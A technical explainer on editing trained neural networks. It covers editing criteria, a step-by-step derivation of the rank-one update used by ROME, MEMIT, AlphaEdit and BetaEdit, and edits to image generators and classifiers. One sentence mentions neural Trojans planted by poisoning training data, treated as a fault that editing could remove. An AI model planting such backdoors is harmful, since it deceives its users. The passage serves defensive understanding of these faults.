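# Editing what neural networks have learned: from image models to text and audio

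## What it means to edit a trained network

Model editing, also called knowledge editing, means changing a small part of a trained neural network to alter one fact or behaviour while leaving everything else the same. An engineer might use it on a language model that still names a former prime minister as the current one, or on a medical image classifier that treats a coloured sticker as a sign of good health. *A Survey on Knowledge Editing of Neural Networks* (Mazzia, Pedrani and colleagues, 2023) defines the task in terms of a model $f$, an input $x_e$ and a desired output $y_e$, where $f(x_e) \neq y_e$. The editor returns a new model $f'$ for which $f'(x_e) = y_e$. Most of the difficulty is in making $f'$ behave correctly on every other input.

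### The parts of a network

A neural network computes its output in stages called layers. A typical layer takes in a list of numbers (a vector), multiplies it by a grid of numbers called a weight matrix, and passes the result through a simple non-linear function, such as one that turns every negative number into zero. In symbols, the vector that leaves layer $l$ is

$$h_l = \sigma(W_l h_{l-1} + b_l),$$

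where $W_l$ is the weight matrix, $b_l$ a vector of offsets and $\sigma$ the non-linear function. The entries of $W_l$ and $b_l$ are the network's weights, or parameters. Training sets them by nudging each one, over and over, in the direction that lowers the error on example data, a procedure called gradient descent. After training they stay fixed. The vectors $h_l$ are the activations, and they are new for every input.

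Many image networks use convolutional layers, which slide small grids of weights, often three by three, across the picture. Each grid computes one number at each position, so the same weights respond to the same pattern wherever it occurs. The numbers from all of a layer's grids at one position form a vector that describes that part of the image. Grids near the input tend to respond to edges and colours, and deeper ones to textures or parts of objects, such as wheels.

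Language models use the transformer design. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector. The vectors pass through a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Attention moves information between positions. In "the capital of France is", for example, the vector at "is" can take up information from "France". The MLP works on each position separately. It widens the vector with one weight matrix, applies a non-linear function, and returns the vector to its original width with a second matrix. Many editing methods change that second matrix, which the rank-one update treats as a lookup table. After the last block, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token.

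A digital sound recording is a list of air-pressure readings, commonly 16,000 a second for speech. Software cuts the recording into short overlapping windows, typically 25 milliseconds long and starting 10 milliseconds apart, and measures the energy at each frequency in each window. These measurements form a spectrogram, a picture with time along one axis and frequency along the other. Each column is called a frame. A transformer can process frames much as it processes tokens, but editing is more awkward with frames because a spoken name stretches over dozens of them, nothing marks where it begins, and no two recordings of it are alike.

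### Why one error is hard to remove

In a university lecture, *Editing the Behaviors of Large Pre-trained Neural Networks*, Mitchell (2022) gave the example of three language models, T5, BART and GPT-3, that all named Theresa May as prime minister of the United Kingdom, although Boris Johnson had replaced her in 2019.

Correcting the training data and training again from scratch is far too expensive a way to fix one wrong name. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks training costs, estimates in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent about $500 million on final training runs in 2024, and Epoch AI (2026) finds that training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year. A much cheaper fix is to put a table in front of the model that intercepts the question and returns a stored answer. But as Sinitsin, Plokhotnyuk and colleagues (2020) point out in *Editable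 Neural Networks*, the table misses a rewording of the question or, for images, a new camera angle.

Fine-tuning, which means continuing the training on a few new examples, takes far less computation than retraining. But each prediction usually depends on all of the network's weights, so a change that corrects one answer can disturb any other. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Large Language Models*, measured an extreme case on GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters. After fine-tuning, the model gave the new answer in 99.9% of cases, but it kept its old answer on only 1% of unrelated questions, even though they had fine-tuned only the part of the network that an editing method would have changed.

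Damage also builds up from one correction to the next. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) trained the model Qwen3-4B on twenty invented facts, one after another. One such fact was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. When the training data for each fact repeated one statement in two formats, the final model correctly answered 1% of questions about the first nineteen facts. When each fact had 24 varied examples, it correctly answered 46%. In a separate experiment, switching the later facts from repeated to varied examples raised retention of an earlier fact by 37.6 percentage points, whereas the kind of data used for the earlier fact made no clear difference. Forgotten facts still left a partial trace in the model. Among facts trained with repeated statements on which the model now failed every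 question, the statement's log-probability retained a median of 69% of its original gain.

Forgetting is avoidable in some settings. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, had a model generate text before fine-tuning and then penalised any change in its predictions on that text. The penalty almost eliminated forgetting in a one-billion-parameter Llama model learning to write Verilog, a language for describing hardware. It worked less well on a small model that long training had left with no spare capacity. These tests concern whole skills and languages, so they do not show how well the penalty would protect related facts when a single fact is corrected. Still, the results make fine-tuning a stronger alternative to editing than older comparisons suggest.

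### Editing and its neighbours

*A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) sorts 48 ways of altering a trained model, partly by what changes and how long the change lasts. Those two criteria distinguish editing fairly clearly from four techniques that people easily confuse with it, as the example of the outdated prime minister shows.

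To fine-tune the network, the engineer collects sentences that name Johnson as prime minister and uses gradient descent to adjust all or many of the weights. The change is permanent, and the basic procedure does not stop it from affecting what the network has learned about other subjects.

Retrieval does not change the model's weights. A search system finds a current document that names Johnson and adds it to the prompt, and the model answers from that document. Without the document, the model again answers "Theresa May".

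Unlearning aims to remove knowledge from a model. The model should stop giving Theresa May as the answer, without having to give another name instead. One common method applies gradient ascent to the items to forget. Afdideh and colleagues warn that no available test can guarantee that the knowledge is gone.

Steering adds a vector to the activations while the model runs. The vector might be the average difference between activations on text about Johnson and on text about May. The stored weights don't change, and the effect ends when the software stops adding the vector. Because the vector acts on whatever text the model is processing, steering is better suited to changing a general tendency, such as tone, than a single fact, such as who holds an office.

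Editing writes the correction into the weights, so no document has to accompany the prompt. The change is permanent, as in fine-tuning, but the engineer computes it for this one association, so that the model answers "Johnson" when asked about the office and answers questions about May's life as it did before.

Editing overlaps with unlearning and fine-tuning. Afdideh and colleagues acknowledge that editing is hard to distinguish from unlearning when a correction must first erase the old association. Some editing methods compute their change by gradient steps, which makes them a tightly constrained form of fine-tuning. Yao and colleagues even count systems that store corrections in an external memory, which is a loose use of the term because the network itself doesn't change.

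### Two kinds of target

Most research on editing language models focuses on facts. Researchers write a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (France, capital, Paris). An edit then names the old object and the new one. *SCAN* (2026), which proposes an editing method for language models, uses the notation $e = (s, r, o, o^*)$, so the running example becomes (United Kingdom, prime minister, Theresa May, Boris Johnson). This form is convenient because each edit has a definite right answer. Many test edits are deliberately false, which makes it easy to distinguish the effect of the edit from what the model would have answered anyway. Mitchell showed a model after an edit that changed Barack Obama's spouse to Taylor Swift. The model also generated the claim that the couple had met on the set of *The Hunger Games*.

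The other kind of target is a behaviour. For example, a classifier trained on photographs of skin in which coloured patches appeared only beside benign lesions may classify any lesion with a patch as benign. It has learned a spurious correlation, a feature that accompanies the right answer in the training data but is irrelevant to it. The fault affects an open-ended set of images, so there is no single question and answer to correct. If $x$ is a photograph without a patch and $\tilde{x}$ is the same photograph with one, the aim is $f'(\tilde{x}) = f(x)$ for every lesion, with $f'(x) = f(x)$ as before. A neural Trojan, a fault that an attacker plants by poisoning the training data, has the same structure, with the attacker's trigger in place of the patch.

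### Four criteria for a good edit

Researchers judge an edit by four scores. Each is an average, written $\mathbb{E}$, of $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$, which equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

Reliability, or efficacy, is the share of edited cases in which the model now gives the intended answer:

$$\text{reliability} = \mathbb{E}_{(x_e,\,y_e)}\ \mathbf{1}[f'(x_e) = y_e].$$

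"Who is the prime minister of the UK?" must return Boris Johnson.

Generality asks for the same answer across a neighbourhood $N(x_e)$ of equivalent inputs, such as "Who is the UK PM?":

$$\text{generality} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in N(x_e)}\ \mathbf{1}[f'(x) = y_e].$$

Which inputs count as equivalent depends on the medium. For models that take images and text, *ROSE* (2026) treats transformed versions of the picture as equivalent. For audio-language models, which join a language model to an audio encoder, *SAKE* (2025) treats other recordings that express the same emotion as equivalent.

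Locality, or specificity, is the share of unrelated inputs $O(x_e)$ on which the model behaves as it did before:

$$\text{locality} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in O(x_e)}\ \mathbf{1}[f'(x) = f(x)].$$

"What team does Messi play for?" should return whatever it returned earlier, even if that was wrong.

Portability covers a set $P(x_e)$ of questions whose answers follow from the edited fact, each paired with its new correct answer $y$:

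$$\text{portability} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y) \in P(x_e)}\ \mathbf{1}[f'(x) = y].$$

If an edit changes the British prime minister from Theresa May to Boris Johnson, the model's answer to "In which city was the British prime minister born?" must also change, from Eastbourne to New York. Asking for the prime minister's party would not test the edit, because May and Johnson are both Conservatives and an unedited model would pass. Yao and colleagues, who introduced this measure, also asked the reverse question ("Which office does Boris Johnson hold?") and replaced the subject with an alias.

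Mitchell worked through three outcomes that show why no single score is enough. In a successful edit, both wordings of the question return "Boris Johnson" and the answer about Messi's club doesn't change, so reliability, generality and locality are all 1. If only the exact wording used in the edit returns "Boris Johnson", generality falls to 0. If the model answers "Boris Johnson" to every question, including the one about Messi's club, reliability and generality are still 1 but locality is 0.

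Messi is also an easy test. Mitchell observed that edits fail mostly near the border of their scope, on questions such as who the deputy prime minister is. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) includes a stricter check, in which the model must still name Jeremy Hunt as Chancellor after an edit that makes Rishi Sunak prime minister.

Locality is the score that researchers most often measure badly. Many tests compare the edited model with a fixed answer key instead of with the model before the edit. In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked an unedited Llama 3 model 2,000 locality questions from a standard test set. Only about 33% of its answers matched the key in meaning, and only 0.5% of those matched its exact wording. Researchers who use an answer key therefore attribute to the edit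 discrepancies that already existed. Liu and colleagues recommend comparing the model's full output probabilities before and after the edit, which also detects changes too small to alter the top answer.

All four scores can describe a single edit or a series. In sequential editing, the engineer applies many edits to the same model without resetting it. Later edits can undo earlier ones, so Mazzia and colleagues advise retesting the early edits on the final model.

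### Origins

The first editing systems have been superseded, but the criteria for judging edits come largely from them. In 2020 Sinitsin and colleagues set out three requirements, reliability, locality and efficiency, and proposed training networks so that later corrections would do little harm. During training, their method repeatedly made a trial edit and penalised the side effects. On a small image-classification task, forcing one picture into a new class by ordinary gradient descent shifted the network's overall test error by 3.8 percentage points on average. A better update rule, confined to one group of layers, reduced the shift to 1.77 points, and the special training reduced it to 0.86. Training took about 2.5 times as long, and the method did not work on networks already trained in the usual way.

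Learned editors removed that restriction in 2021. De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021), in *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, trained a second network that takes in a question and its new answer and outputs a change to the original model's weights. When it corrected a model that had given "Namibia" as the capital of Namibia, the answer to a reworded question also changed to Windhoek. Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, extended the approach to models with more than ten billion parameters. Their editor transforms the fine-tuning gradient. For one example at one position, a layer's gradient is the product of a column vector and a row vector, so the editor handles only $2d$ numbers for a $d \times d$ weight matrix instead of $d^2$. Both editors must be trained on a set of practice edits before they can correct anything. Locate-then-edit methods do not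 need a trained editor. They find the layer responsible for a behaviour and compute a change to its weights directly.

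## The rank-one update, which treats a layer as a lookup table

Most locate-then-edit methods compute the change to a layer from a formula short enough to work through by hand. *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (Bau, Liu and colleagues, 2020) derived the formula for networks that generate images. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) adapted it to facts in language models under the name ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). The formula needs the layer's weights, one input vector, the vector the layer should now return for that input, and statistics about the layer's other inputs.

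### Keys and values

The layer's input vector is the key $k$, and its output is the value $v = Wk$. In a transformer, $W$ is the second matrix of an MLP. In GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, each key has 6,400 numbers and each value 1,600.

A convolutional layer can also be treated as a lookup table after some rearrangement. Bau and colleagues take the features at one position of the image as the key. In their example, a layer with three-by-three grids of weights turns 512 numbers per position into 256. Each position's 512 numbers affect nine output positions, so the value has $9 \times 256 = 2{,}304$ numbers and the weights form a $2{,}304 \times 512$ matrix.

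Storing pairs in a matrix is easy when the keys all have length one and are perpendicular to each other. The matrix is then

$$W = \sum_i v_i k_i^\top,$$

where $\top$ turns a column into a row, so that each term is a column times a row. Multiplying $W$ by $k_j$ returns exactly $v_j$, because $k_i^\top k_j = 0$ for every other key. But keys with $N$ numbers leave room for only $N$ perpendicular ones, and a trained layer handles far more inputs than that. Bau and colleagues take the way round this limit from work by Teuvo Kohonen in the 1970s, who let the keys overlap and chose the matrix that minimises the total squared error. The price of overlap is that changing the value for one key also changes the values for others.

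### Deriving the update

Let the columns of $K$ be the stored keys and the columns of $V$ their values. The edit should send a key $k_*$ to a new value $v_*$ and otherwise keep the error as small as possible:

$$\min_{W'} \|W'K - V\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad W'k_* = v_*,$$

where $\|\cdot\|^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. Without the constraint, setting the derivative to zero gives the condition for the best matrix,

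$$WKK^\top = VK^\top.$$

Meng and colleagues assume that training has left $W$ at this optimum, but the derivation works without that assumption. If $V$ contains the values the layer currently returns, then $V = WK$ and the condition holds for any $W$.

The standard way to include the constraint is a Lagrange multiplier, here a vector $\Lambda$ with one entry for each number in the value. Subtracting $\Lambda^\top(W'k_* - v_*)$ from half the squared error, and again setting the derivative to zero, gives

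$$W'KK^\top = VK^\top + \Lambda k_*^\top.$$

Now write $C = KK^\top$ and subtract the earlier condition. Most terms cancel:

$$(W' - W)\,C = \Lambda k_*^\top, \qquad \text{so} \qquad W' = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top.$$

Only $\Lambda$ is still unknown. Multiplying both sides by $k_*$ and applying the constraint gives $Wk_* + \Lambda\,(k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*) = v_*$. The expression in brackets is a single number, so dividing by it yields the complete formula:

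$$W' = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}.$$

The change is called "rank one" because it is one column times one row. In GPT-2 XL the matrix has about 10.2 million weights, but 8,000 numbers specify the change. The column is the residual $\delta = v_* - Wk_*$, the difference between the value the engineer wants and the value the layer gives. The row depends only on the keys, so an engineer can compute $C$ once and reuse it for every edit.

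The formula also gives the effect on any other key $k$:

$$W'k = Wk + \alpha(k)\,\delta, \qquad \alpha(k) = \frac{k^\top C^{-1} k_*}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}.$$

For every key, the update adds the same residual to the layer's output, scaled by a factor $\alpha$ that depends on the key. For $k_*$, $\alpha$ is 1. A reworded question produces a slightly different key, and the edit carries over to it only if $\alpha$ is still close to 1. For an unrelated question, $\alpha$ should be close to 0. Within the edited layer, $\alpha$ therefore determines both generality and locality. But the minimisation concerns only this layer's output. Later layers may amplify a small shift or cancel a large one, so the formula does not guarantee the model's final answers.

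Image networks usually apply further non-linear steps after the matrix multiplication, in which case no formula gives $\Lambda$ directly. Bau and colleagues therefore keep the direction $C^{-1}k_*$ and search for $\Lambda$ by gradient descent. To change a region larger than one position, they allow several such directions, which raises the rank of the update.

### An example by hand

Suppose that a layer has two stored keys, $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$, and that

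$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The layer returns $(2,0)$ for the key $(1,0)$ and $(3,3)$ for the key $(1,1)$. The edit should make it return $v_* = (5,1)$ for $k_* = (1,0)$, so the residual is $\delta = (3,1)$. The key statistics are

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad C^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

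Therefore $C^{-1}k_* = (1,-1)$ and $k_*^\top C^{-1}k_* = 1$, and the new matrix is

$$W' = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & -2 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

It returns $(5,1)$ for $(1,0)$, as intended, and still returns $(3,3)$ for $(1,1)$, because $(1,-1)$ is perpendicular to $(1,1)$.

A naive update ignores $C$ and adds the residual along $k_*$ itself, giving $W + \delta k_*^\top$. That matrix also returns $(5,1)$ for $(1,0)$. But for $(1,1)$ it returns $(6,4)$, the old value plus the full residual. The naive update leaves the other stored values unchanged only when $k_*$ is perpendicular to their keys.

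Two independent keys in two dimensions are a lucky case, since a direction that spares the other key always exists. With a third stored key, $(0,1)$, no direction spares both of the others. Now $C$ has 2s on the diagonal and 1s elsewhere, and the row of the update becomes $(1, -\tfrac{1}{2})$. The stored values shift as follows:

| Stored key | Naive update | Rank-one update |
|---|---|---|
| $(1,0)$, the edited key | $\delta$ | $\delta$ |
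| $(1,1)$ | $\delta$ | $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta$ |
| $(0,1)$ | $0$ | $-\tfrac{1}{2}\delta$ |
| Total squared shift | $2\|\delta\|^2$ | $1.5\|\delta\|^2$ |

The rank-one update has the smaller total, but it disturbs a key that the naive update does not affect. Real layers have many more keys than dimensions, so every edit involves a similar compromise.

### Many edits at once

For a batch of edits, put the new keys in a matrix $K_1$ and their target values in $V_1$, and call the keys to preserve $K_0$, with values $V_0 = WK_0$. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, whose method goes by the name MEMIT, drop the hard constraint and minimise both errors together:

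$$\min_{\Delta}\ \|(W+\Delta)K_0 - V_0\|^2 + \|(W+\Delta)K_1 - V_1\|^2.$$

The same steps as before, with $C_0 = K_0K_0^\top$ and $R = V_1 - WK_1$ for the residuals, lead to

$$\Delta = R\,K_1^\top\,(C_0 + K_1K_1^\top)^{-1}.$$

Without the hard constraint, the edit can fall short of its target. In the example with two stored keys, the formula gives $\Delta = \delta\,(\tfrac{1}{2}, -\tfrac{1}{2})$. The key $(1,1)$ is again unaffected, but $(1,0)$ moves only halfway to its new value, because the stored set still contains $(1,0)$ with its old value and the objective weights old and new equally. If the stored keys are weighted one ninth as much, $(1,0)$ moves 90% of the way.

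MEMIT sets this balance with a number $\lambda$, where $C_0 = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[kk^\top]$. A typical value is 15,000, which gives the stored keys as much weight as 15,000 average ones. A larger $\lambda$ preserves more of the model's behaviour but weakens the edits.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, connect the soft and hard versions by giving the new pairs a weight $\lambda_1$ and the stored pairs a weight $\lambda_2$. As $\lambda_1$ grows without limit, the solution becomes

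$$\Delta = R\,(K_1^\top C_0^{-1} K_1)^{-1} K_1^\top C_0^{-1},$$

which meets every target exactly and, for a single edit, is the rank-one formula. It requires the edited keys to be independent. Two facts about the same person can break that condition, because ROME and MEMIT compute the key from the subject's name alone. No matrix can return two different values for one key. The soft version then settles near the average of the two targets, which may express neither fact well.

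Edits that arrive one at a time raise a further difficulty. If the engineer computed $C_0$ before the first edit, nothing in the formula protects that edit from the next one. The remedy is to add each edited key to the statistics. Let a matrix $A$ start out as $\lambda_2 C_0$. For each edit, with key $k$ and target $v$, the engineer first adds $\lambda_1 kk^\top$ to $A$ and then changes the current weights $W$ to

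$$W' = W + \lambda_1\,(v - Wk)\,k^\top A^{-1}.$$

Liu and colleagues prove that this sequence ends at exactly the matrix that a single batch edit would produce. The proof covers one layer whose keys and targets stay fixed. When a method edits several layers, a change to an early layer alters the keys that reach the later ones, so the equality no longer holds.

### Confining the change to unused directions

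MEMIT balances the stored keys against the new ones. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, try to avoid the trade-off altogether by allowing only changes that have no effect on the protected keys. They look for a matrix $P$ with $PK_0 = 0$. Any change of the form $\Delta P$ then leaves the protected values as they were:

$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0 = V_0.$$

To build $P$, they compute the eigenvectors of $C_0$. The eigenvalue for a direction is the sum of the squared lengths that the stored keys have along it, so an eigenvalue of zero marks a direction that no stored key uses. Together these unused directions form the null space. With the corresponding eigenvectors as the columns of $U$, the projection is $P = UU^\top$. The update that fits the new values, avoids disturbing the keys $K_p$ of earlier edits, and keeps the change small is

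$$\Delta_{\text{AlphaEdit}} = R\,K_1^\top P\,(K_pK_p^\top P + K_1K_1^\top P + I)^{-1}.$$

Compared with MEMIT, $P$ has appeared and the term $K_0K_0^\top$ has gone.

In the two-dimensional example, suppose $(1,1)$ is the only protected key. The unused direction is $(1,-1)$, and projecting $k_* = (1,0)$ onto it gives $(\tfrac{1}{2}, -\tfrac{1}{2})$. Apart from the penalty on large changes, AlphaEdit therefore makes the same update as the rank-one formula. If $(1,0)$ is also protected, no unused direction remains, so no edit is possible.

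Real layers resemble that second situation. Liu, Liu and Li (2026), in *BetaEdit*, point out that the stored keys typically extend in every direction, so the true null space contains only the zero vector. AlphaEdit can make edits at all because it counts eigenvalues up to 0.01 as zero. The protected keys extend slightly in the directions it treats as unused, and each edit shifts their values a little. Over a long series of edits these shifts add up, in some cases to more than MEMIT's. BetaEdit keeps the projection but puts the preservation term back:

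$$\Delta = R\,K_1^\top P\,\bigl(\lambda_2 I + (K_1K_1^\top + \lambda_1 K_0K_0^\top)P\bigr)^{-1}.$$

Even an exact null space would give limited protection. Suresh and Hariharan (2026) note in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* that the guarantee covers only the fixed sample of keys used to compute $P$, and that it assumes the engineer has found the right key for the fact.

### When the stored keys are the wrong ones

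The rank-one formula contains $C^{-1}$, which exists only if there are as many linearly independent stored keys as there are numbers in a key. For GPT-2 XL, that number is 6,400. In practice, MEMIT uses 44 million tokens of text, according to *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation* (2025), and collecting the statistics for $C$ usually takes tens of hours.

When there are few stored keys, or the input is of an unfamiliar kind, $k_*$ can have a component $q$ perpendicular to every stored key. Engineers usually make $C$ invertible by adding a small multiple of the identity matrix, $\lambda I$. But $(C + \lambda I)^{-1}q = q/\lambda$, so the smaller $\lambda$ is, the more $q$ dominates the update.

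Adding a third dimension to the example shows how badly this can go. Let the stored keys be $(1,0,0)$ and $(1,1,0)$, let $k_* = (1, 0, 0.1)$, and let $\lambda = 0.001$. The direction of the update is then about $(1, -1, 100)$. After dividing by $k_*^\top(C+\lambda I)^{-1}k_* \approx 11$, the value for the stored key $(1,0,0)$ shifts by only 9% of the residual, and the value for $(1,1,0)$ hardly shifts at all. But if the network also uses the key $(0,0,1)$, which the sample missed, its value shifts by about nine times the residual. A very large $\lambda$ does not solve this, because it makes $C + \lambda I$ nearly proportional to the identity and brings back the naive update.

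Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, identify this out-of-span problem and conclude that it disrupts the associations already stored in the layer. Their proof supports only the narrower conclusion that the update harms keys missing from the sample. Since $q$ is perpendicular to the stored keys, the part of the update along $q$ does not change their values. An engineer who checks the edit on the same sample would therefore not notice this harm.

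Including $k_*$ itself among the stored keys does not remove the problem, though they also argue that it does. It makes $q$ zero by definition, but the update stays the same, because adding $k_*k_*^\top$ to $C$ changes only the length of $C^{-1}k_*$, which the formula divides out. It helps to add other keys that extend along the original $q$. If the sample in the example also contains $(0,0,1)$, the shift in that key's value falls from nine times the residual to about a tenth of it.

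Even if $C$ is invertible, it can come from unsuitable data, because the update protects keys that occur often in the sample more than rare ones. If $(1,1)$, one of the three stored keys in the table, occurs nine times in the sample, its shift falls from half the residual to a tenth, while the shift of $(0,1)$ grows from half to nine tenths. ROME and MEMIT collect their statistics from Wikipedia text. If people mostly use the edited model to write code, the formula will still protect keys according to how often they occur in Wikipedia, which may be a poor match for that use.

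Unfamiliar data can make $k_*$ unreliable too. Yang and colleagues assume that the squared error in estimating a key is inversely proportional to the number of examples. An engineer would then need four times as many examples to guarantee half the error, and even more if the new data vary widely.

### Five choices

The algebra takes the key, the target value and the statistics as given. Anyone who applies it to a real network has to make five choices.

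1. What counts as the key. For a fact, Meng and colleagues use the vector that enters the second MLP matrix at the last token of the subject, such as "States" in "United States". Preceding words alter that vector, so they average it over 50 short random prefixes. In an image generator, the user marks a few places that should change, such as the heads of several horses. To correct a classifier, Yang and colleagues take the features of an image that contains the misleading pattern.

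2. Where the target value comes from. ROME leaves the weights alone and adjusts the layer's output vector by gradient descent until the model gives the new answer. A second term in the objective keeps the model's continuation of "[subject] is a" close to the original, so that the edit doesn't change what kind of thing the subject is. Images allow more direct methods. Bau and colleagues copy the features of an object from another generated picture, and Yang and colleagues use the value that the same layer returns for a clean version of the image.

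3. Which data supply $C$. They should resemble the inputs on which the model's behaviour must not change, and they need to include keys that share the unusual components of $k_*$. If the model has already had edits, their keys belong in $C$ as well.

4. Which layer to change. The lookup-table view suits some layers better than others. Bau and colleagues rendered small patches of features on their own and compared them with the same patches cropped from full images. In the image generator StyleGAN2, layers 6 to 11 depended least on neighbouring patches, which makes them the most suitable for editing. ROME chooses a middle layer by causal tracing, and MEMIT divides the change among several, six in the case of GPT-J. Yang and colleagues show that the immediate effect of an update varies with the layer and the input, so no fixed choice is always best.

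5. How to test the result. The shift in the layer's output on keys outside the sample is quick to compute, but only the model's answers show whether the edit worked, and the pass mark matters. On CounterFact, a test set of deliberately false facts, Meng and colleagues count an edit as effective if the new answer is more probable than the old one. An edit can pass with probabilities of 2% and 1% even if the model's top answer is something else entirely. On zsRE, a set of factual questions, they require the new answer to come first. They also check longer passages of generated text for repetition, since a model that writes "baseball baseball baseball" could pass either test.

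## Editing image classifiers and image generators

Researchers first tried the rank-one update on image models, where anyone can see whether an edit worked and what else it changed. The methods date from 2020 to 2024, and the networks they were tested on are now outdated. In 2025 and 2026, researchers have mostly measured what the methods damage and what they fail to remove.

### Rewriting a rule in an image generator

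Bau and colleagues edited generative adversarial networks (GANs), which were the leading image generators in 2020. A GAN turns a list of random numbers into a picture, so a single set of weights can produce any number of pictures of churches or faces. Unlike retouching a single picture, changing the weights affects every picture that contains the relevant feature.

Their interface has three steps: copy, paste and context. To put hats on horses, the user paints over a rider's helmet in one generated picture and pastes it onto a horse's head in another. The software shrinks the painted region to the resolution of the chosen layer and takes the features there as the target value. The features that enter the layer at the horse's head are the key. The user then marks the heads of a few other horses, and the software combines their features into one direction for the update. This last step determines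 how widely the change applies. After about eight seconds of computation, the generator draws hats on horses of many kinds and poses.

Researchers measured the effects of editing a church generator to draw spires or trees in place of domes, and a face generator to add open-mouthed smiles. Each test used 10,000 images. Other networks measured how many dome pixels had changed to the new object, or how many faces were smiling. The researchers measured damage elsewhere in the picture with LPIPS, a score for how different two images look, which is 0 for identical images.

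| Method | Domes to spires: success / damage | Domes to trees: success / damage | Smiles: success / damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, constrained direction | 92.0% / 0.02 | 48.7% / 0.03 | 84.4% / 0.04 |
| One layer, any direction | 80.7% / 0.29 | 41.3% / 0.45 | 90.9% / 0.30 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 41.2% / 0.36 | 10.2% / 0.31 | 85.8% / 0.40 |

The first two methods change the same layer, yet the damage is 7 to 15 times greater without the constraint on direction. Restricting the edit to one layer therefore does little to protect the rest of the picture. The constraint also weakens the edit. The constrained update raised the share of smiling faces by only six percentage points from 78.4%, about half the increase from the unconstrained one.

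The same method can remove unwanted features such as watermarks, which the church generator had learned to draw from stock photographs. In 1,000 of its images, 64 visible watermarks appeared in the middle and 26 at the bottom. Switching off the 30 internal features most closely correlated with the watermark text removed those in the middle but left six at the bottom. Switching off 60 left four and began to distort the buildings. A rank-one update, based on ten annotated images and one example of a successful removal, removed all the visible watermarks.

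Bau and colleagues also changed how a generator of kitchen scenes related distant parts of an image. The generator drew reflections on shiny tables when there were bright windows in the wall. Using 15 pairs of scenes that differed only in their windows, they found a change to one layer, in a single direction, that reversed this relationship, so that adding windows made the reflections dimmer.

### Making a classifier treat snow as road

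A classifier that recognises vehicles on asphalt may fail when snow covers the road. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021), in *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*, corrected this using an ordinary photograph and a copy in which snow replaces the road. The key is the features that enter the chosen layer for the snowy copy, and the value is the layer's output for the original. After the edit, the layer responds to snow as it used to respond to asphalt, so the later layers work as they would for an ordinary road. The calculation uses no class label, so the edit isn't tied to the kind of vehicle in the example.

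They used a single pair of images, a photograph of a police van from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and a copy in which they had marked the road by hand and covered it with a snow texture. They then tested the classifier, a convolutional network called VGG16, on real photographs of seven other classes in snow, including fire trucks and school buses. Each class had about 20 photographs, except traffic lights, which had nine. The edit lowered the error rate across several classes. Fine-tuning on the same example did not help, whether it changed only that layer or the later layers too.

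The edit could have reduced accuracy on classes for which snow is a useful clue, such as skis. On the 246 ImageNet test images that contain snow, accuracy fell from 92.27% to 91.05%, which is three fewer images classified correctly. Santurkar and colleagues still advise against this edit where snow is essential for recognising a class.

Their second case was a spurious correlation in CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a caption. CLIP can act as a classifier if the user supplies one caption per class. Other researchers had found that attaching a paper label reading "iPod" to household objects makes CLIP classify them as iPods. Santurkar and colleagues reproduced the fault with six objects, including a teapot, a mug and a wine bottle. CLIP classified the objects correctly when the paper was blank.

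This time the edit made the layer treat the written word as a blank patch. One example was again enough to correct every error, whether it was a photograph of a teapot with a handwritten label or an ImageNet picture of a can opener with typed text pasted on it. Fine-tuning several layers corrected many of the errors too, but only with carefully chosen settings. It also made CLIP associate the word "iPod" with the class of the fine-tuning example, or recognise real iPods less often.

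Because these test sets are small, they also built a larger one automatically. Segmentation networks, which label each pixel with the object it belongs to, found items such as wheels in existing photographs. A style-transfer network then redrew the items in one of eight styles, including wood, snow and graffiti. If $N_{\text{pre}}$ and $N_{\text{post}}$ are the numbers of redrawn images that the classifier gets wrong before and after the edit, the share of errors corrected is

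$$\frac{N_{\text{pre}} - N_{\text{post}}}{N_{\text{pre}}},$$

which is negative when an edit causes more errors than it fixes. With three examples from one class, say cars with wooden wheels, editing often reduced errors on other classes, such as scooters with wooden wheels, by more than 20 percentage points. Fine-tuning corrected errors on cars but typically caused more errors than it fixed on the other classes.

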